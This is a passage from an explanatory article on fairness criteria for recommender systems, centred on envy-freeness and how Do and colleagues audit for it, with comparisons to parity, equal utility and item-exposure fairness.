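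Deldjoo and colleagues use the example to argue that fairness need not mean equality. They let the designer choose a target, such as twice as many relevant items for paying customers as for others. But the measure still depends only on how relevant items are divided between the groups, not on how many there are in total.

Rampisela and colleagues' measure of individual fairness can also favor poor recommenders, because users who all receive useless suggestions differ little from one another. On three of their four datasets, its ranking of seven recommenders was close to the reverse of their ranking by quality. On one video dataset, the fairest recommender by this measure had an NDCG of 0.009, while the best recommender reached 0.038.

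Some methods narrow a gap without an overall loss. Li and colleagues proposed reordering recommendations to bring the least active users closer to the most active ones. Baidya and colleagues note that this made recommendations worse for the advantaged users. But when Boratto and colleagues applied the method to men and women on MovieLens, it reduced the gap in NDCG from 0.020 to 0.015 with one model and left the overall score at 0.123, so women's lists improved as men's got slightly worse. It is hard to see why men should lose anything here, since film recommendations aren't scarce unless providers are guaranteed an audience, and a worse list for a man frees up nothing for a woman.

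## Envy-free recommendation

In *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) call a recommender fair if no user would be better off with another user's recommendations. This criterion does not require recommendations to be equally good for all users. It extends work on preference-based fairness for classifiers by Zafar, Kim, Ustun and their colleagues.

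Suppose the system has a policy π_m for each user m, which sets the chance of recommending item a in context x, such as after a certain song. Let q_m(x) be how often the user is in that context, and let ρ_m(a | x) be the average reward the user gets from the item there, from 0 to 1. The user's utility from any policy π is

u_m(π) = Σ q_m(x) × π(a | x) × ρ_m(a | x)

where the sum runs over all contexts and items. The system is ε-envy-free if, for every two users m and n,

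u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε

For example, Ann enjoys 90% of jazz songs and 40% of rock songs. Her recommendations are half jazz and half rock, so her utility is 0.65. Ben's recommendations are all jazz and would give her a utility of 0.9. Her envy of Ben is the difference, 0.25, and doesn't depend on whether Ben likes jazz.

### The case against parity and equal utility

Earlier audits mostly tested for equal user utility or recommendation parity, which requires the system to recommend the same mix of items to every user or group. Do and colleagues, like Yao and Huang, object that a difference between groups may reflect their members' tastes.

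Meta's settlement over housing ads uses a form of recommendation parity. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among the people eligible to see that ad. If men have 50% of the eligible views but 40% of the ad's, the gap is 10 points. The gap between the sexes must be below 10 points for 91.7% of ads with at least 1,000 views. This calculation doesn't account for what people want, which is easier to defend for housing than for films, since nearly everyone needs a home. It also counts views instead of people, so Meta could close a gap by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few users.

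Equal user utility takes account of taste, since it requires everyone to get the same utility from their own recommendations. However, like Hossain and colleagues' group equitability, it compares satisfaction between people. If Ann clicks on nine recommendations out of ten and Ben on five, Ann isn't necessarily happier. The envy test avoids this problem by comparing two sets of recommendations from one person's point of view.

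Equal utility can also require leveling down. If the best possible recommendations give Ann a utility of 0.9 and Ben, who likes very little, only 0.5, the system can equalize utility only by making Ann's recommendations worse. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, similarly argue that unequal utility is a symptom of a system that fails some of its users. Penalizing the gap makes users compete for good recommendations, although there are enough for everyone.

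To measure the damage done by penalizing unequal utility, Do and colleagues computed the optimal policies with and without a heavy penalty. They counted a user as envious if that user would gain more than 0.05 in utility from someone else's policy.

| | Last.fm, no penalty | Last.fm, penalty | MovieLens, no penalty | MovieLens, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total utility | 1,726 | 1,552 | 1,761 | 1,671 |
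| Average envy | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Envious users | 0% | 61% | 0% | 13% |

The penalty lowered total utility by 10% on Last.fm and 5% on MovieLens. It also created envy because it led the system to give easily pleased users poor recommendations, and many of them would have preferred another user's.

This experiment used simulated preferences. Do and colleagues used matrix factorization to estimate how much each of about 1,900 Last.fm users would like each of 2,500 items, then treated the estimates as the users' true preferences. They did the same for the 2,000 MovieLens users with the most ratings. A penalty can't raise the highest possible total, so some loss was certain, but its size could differ with real tastes, which are probably less regular than a model's estimates.

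### Optimal recommendations are envy-free

The zeros in the table follow from a two-line proof. Let π_m* be the policy that gives user m the highest utility. For any other user n,

u_m(π_m*) = max u_m(π) ≥ u_m(π_n*)

so m does not envy n. Unlike parity and equal utility, then, envy-freeness never prevents a platform from giving everyone what they like most. The proof assumes that any number of users can receive the same item.

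The same proof shows why a platform can't use its own predictions to detect envy. If it always recommends what it predicts a user will like most, its predictions will never show envy, however wrong they are. Suppose a woman who would love physics gets only design courses, while a man gets physics. She would prefer his recommendations, but a model that underestimates her interest in physics will predict that she prefers her own. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a similar warning about envy measures based on predicted preferences.

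If a woman would prefer a man's recommendations to her own, an auditor could detect this envy by showing her some of his. This would work even if the model's average error for women were zero, in which case Yao and Huang's measures could miss the envy. The auditor also wouldn't need to know her sex.

### How the audit works

Do and colleagues treat the audit of one user as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can learn about them only by playing. Here, the machines are the user's own policy and the policies of K other users. The audit has five steps:

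1. All K other policies start as candidates.
2. In each round, the algorithm picks a remaining candidate at random and shows the user what that policy would recommend in the same context. It shows the user's own recommendation instead if the trial might break a limit on harm, or if its estimate for the user's own policy is less precise than its estimate for some candidate.
3. It records whether the user liked the recommendation and updates that policy's confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the policy's true utility for this user. The width of the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N after N trials.
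4. It drops a candidate when the top of the candidate's interval is no higher than the bottom of the user's own interval plus ε.
5. It reports envy if the bottom of some candidate's interval rises above the top of the user's own. If no candidates remain, it reports that the user has no envy greater than ε.

If another policy is better by less than ε, either answer counts as correct. Without this tolerance, the audit might never end when two policies are almost equally good.

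The limit on harm requires the average utility of everything shown so far to be at least (1 − α) times the utility of the user's own policy. With α = 0.05, the average must never fall more than 5% below that utility. The true utilities are unknown, so the algorithm applies the limit to a pessimistic estimate. Do and colleagues prove that, with a probability the auditor chooses in advance, the audit's answer is correct and the audit stays within the limit throughout.

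In three of four artificial test problems, the audit was shortest with an intermediate limit rather than the loosest one. A stricter limit can shorten the audit because it makes the algorithm show users their own recommendations more often, which narrows the interval it uses in every comparison. The audit can also benefit users who have reason to be envious, because it shows them better recommendations than they usually get.

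The method needs the platform's cooperation. Do and colleagues also say the auditor must make sure the experiment is ethical and doesn't violate anyone's privacy, since one user's recommendations may reveal something about them to another user.

### 41 users and 75 policies

On a platform with a million users, checking every user against every other would take about a trillion comparisons, so Do and colleagues relax the criterion. A user counts as envious only if more than a share γ of other users' policies would be better for them than their own by more than ε. The system passes if no more than a share λ of users are envious.

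With both shares at 10% and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs

ln(3/0.05)/0.1 = 40.9, or 41 users, and

ln(3 × 41/0.05)/ln(1/0.9) = 74.1, or 75 policies for each of them.

These numbers don't depend on how many users the platform has. If more than 10% of users were envious, a random sample of 41 would include none of them at most 1.3% of the time (0.9⁴¹).

The relaxed criterion gives little protection to small groups. A system could pass even if a minority of 5% envied everyone else, and Balcan and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. The criterion can also miss envy among people with rare tastes if fewer than 10% of other users get recommendations that would suit them.

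Auditing each person could take years, even though the sample is small. Using Do and colleagues' formula for the confidence intervals with ε = 0.05, the algorithm has to try a policy about 1,600 times to rule out envy, even if that policy's utility is 0.3 lower than that of the user's own policy. If the two policies are equally good, it needs about 80,000 trials. At 1,600 trials for each of 75 policies, someone who listened to 100 recommended songs a day would need more than three years. Do and colleagues assume that tastes and policies stay the same during the audit, which is unrealistic over years. Auditing whole groups would require less experimentation per person, but their group version works only if members have similar tastes and get similar recommendations.

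### Measuring envy without experiments

Later researchers have measured envy on recorded data instead. Rampisela lists three measures: the average envy across pairs of users, the average of each user's greatest envy, and the share of users whose greatest envy exceeds ε.

Rampisela and colleagues computed all three for seven recommenders, using the items users later chose as evidence of what they liked. With ε = 0.05, between 59% and 71% of users were envious on one film dataset, and between 39% and 91% on a video dataset. These shares probably overstate the problem, because one more relevant item in a list of ten was enough to make a user envious, and some of the thousands of other users' lists will have one more by chance.

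Still, measuring envy can identify a bad recommender. The recommender that left 91% of video users envious was the inaccurate one that scored as fairest on Rampisela and colleagues' own measure.

### Bad recommendations that nobody envies

A recommender that shows everyone the same items is envy-free, just as a single decision rule satisfies preferred treatment. In Do and colleagues' simulations, matrix factorization with vectors limited to one number recommended the same popular items to everyone, so there was no envy. Somewhat longer vectors produced envy, and still longer ones reduced it as the model learned people's tastes better. A platform using vectors of intermediate length could therefore remove envy by shortening them to one number, even though this would make its model worse.

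Adding randomness had a similar effect. Do and colleagues tested a recommender that chose items at random but favored those with high predicted scores. Some users were envious when it strongly favored high-scoring items, but favoring them less made everyone's recommendations more alike and the system envy-free.

In *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) conclude that envy is generally the wrong measure for personalized recommendations. They imagine 99 users who like only blue items and one user from a protected group who likes only red items. Each user gets five recommendations, and each item they like is worth 1.

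| Recommendations | Utility, each blue user | Utility, red user | Total utility | Envious users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four blue and one red for everyone | 4 | 1 | 397 | 0% |
| Five blue for everyone | 5 | 0 | 495 | 0% |
| Two liked and three disliked for everyone | 2 | 2 | 200 | 100% |

The second row shows a flaw in the criterion. The red user gets nothing of value but has nobody to envy, because nobody else gets red items either.

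The third row is less convincing. Aird and colleagues call it perfectly fair because every user has the same utility, but the system gives each user three items they don't like when it could give everyone five they do. A blue user would prefer the red user's list, which contains three blue items, so in this case checking for envy correctly identifies a problem that comparing utilities would miss.

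Do and colleagues prove that an envy-free system is close to optimal if, for every possible taste, at least one user's policy is close to the best one for that taste. A second red user with good recommendations would be enough to reveal that the first one's are bad. The test can therefore detect a system that serves some people worse than others with the same taste, but it can miss one that serves everyone with that taste badly.

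### Fair exposure for items

Some platforms also want to be fair to the people who provide the items. Do and colleagues examine two rules for dividing exposure between categories of items. Under one of them, parity of exposure, each category's share depends on how many items it contains. Every user's recommendations must then satisfy the same constraint, so giving each user the best recommendations that satisfy it causes no envy.

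Equity of exposure makes a category's share proportional to how much the particular user likes its items on average. Because the constraint differs between users, it can create envy. In one example, user 1 values the two items in category A at 1 and 0, and the two in category B at 0.8 and 0.7. The totals are 1 and 1.5, so A must get 40% of the exposure and B 60%. The system does best by recommending only the top item in each category, which gives a utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88.

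User 2 has the opposite tastes and gets 60% of recommendations from A and 40% from B. These recommendations would give user 1 a utility of 0.92, and user 2 would likewise gain from user 1's. The rule gives category B more exposure to user 1 because of an item worth 0.7 that the system never recommends to that user. The envy is only 0.04, so the system is still ε-envy-free with ε = 0.05, but without the rule both users could have a utility of 1.

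In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) apply envy-freeness to the items. Suppose two employers each see one of two job candidates at the top of a list. The first employer's interest is 0.8 in candidate 1 and 0.3 in candidate 2, and the second employer's is 0.5 in candidate 1 and 0.4 in candidate 2.

If exposure has to be proportional to total interest, candidate 1 gets the first employer's top place and 30% of the second's. Candidate 2 gets the other 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to them. Candidate 1's places would be worth 0.42 to candidate 2, so candidate 2 envies candidate 1. A random ranking would also be better for candidate 2, at 0.35.

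Saito and Joachims instead maximize the product of what the candidates get, much as Nash's bargaining solution does. In this example, each employer sees a different candidate first. Candidate 1 gets 0.8 and candidate 2 gets 0.4, and neither would gain by trading places. The total of 1.2 is slightly below the maximum of 1.3.

A platform can also limit the loss to users by guaranteeing items less than the highest achievable level of fairness. In the experiments in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), guarantees of up to 90% of that level caused users little loss on average, but the loss rose steeply beyond that.

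### Jobs and dates

The proof that optimal recommendations are envy-free fails when users compete. On a dating site, people care about how often the site shows them to others, and each place on a user's list can go to only one person. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that maximizing total welfare doesn't guarantee envy-freeness, although an envy-free policy always exists.

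In job recommendation, users can envy no one and still be at a disadvantage. In *FEIR*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that recommends the same job to two people. Neither envies the other's recommendation, but one has an 80% chance of getting the job and the other only 40%. Li and colleagues call this disadvantage "inferiority" and measure it by adding up these gaps in chances over all the jobs recommended to both people.

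One method adjusts a recommender's scores to reduce envy and inferiority together. On data from the job site CareerBuilder, with one recommendation per person, it cut the sum of the two to 14% of its original level while keeping at least 95% of the original utility. An earlier method for spreading applicants across jobs cut the sum only to 64%. With 100 recommendations per person, the two methods were almost equal, at 37% and 39%. The original recommendations had inferiority but no envy, because the tests measured envy with the same scores that had produced the recommendations.
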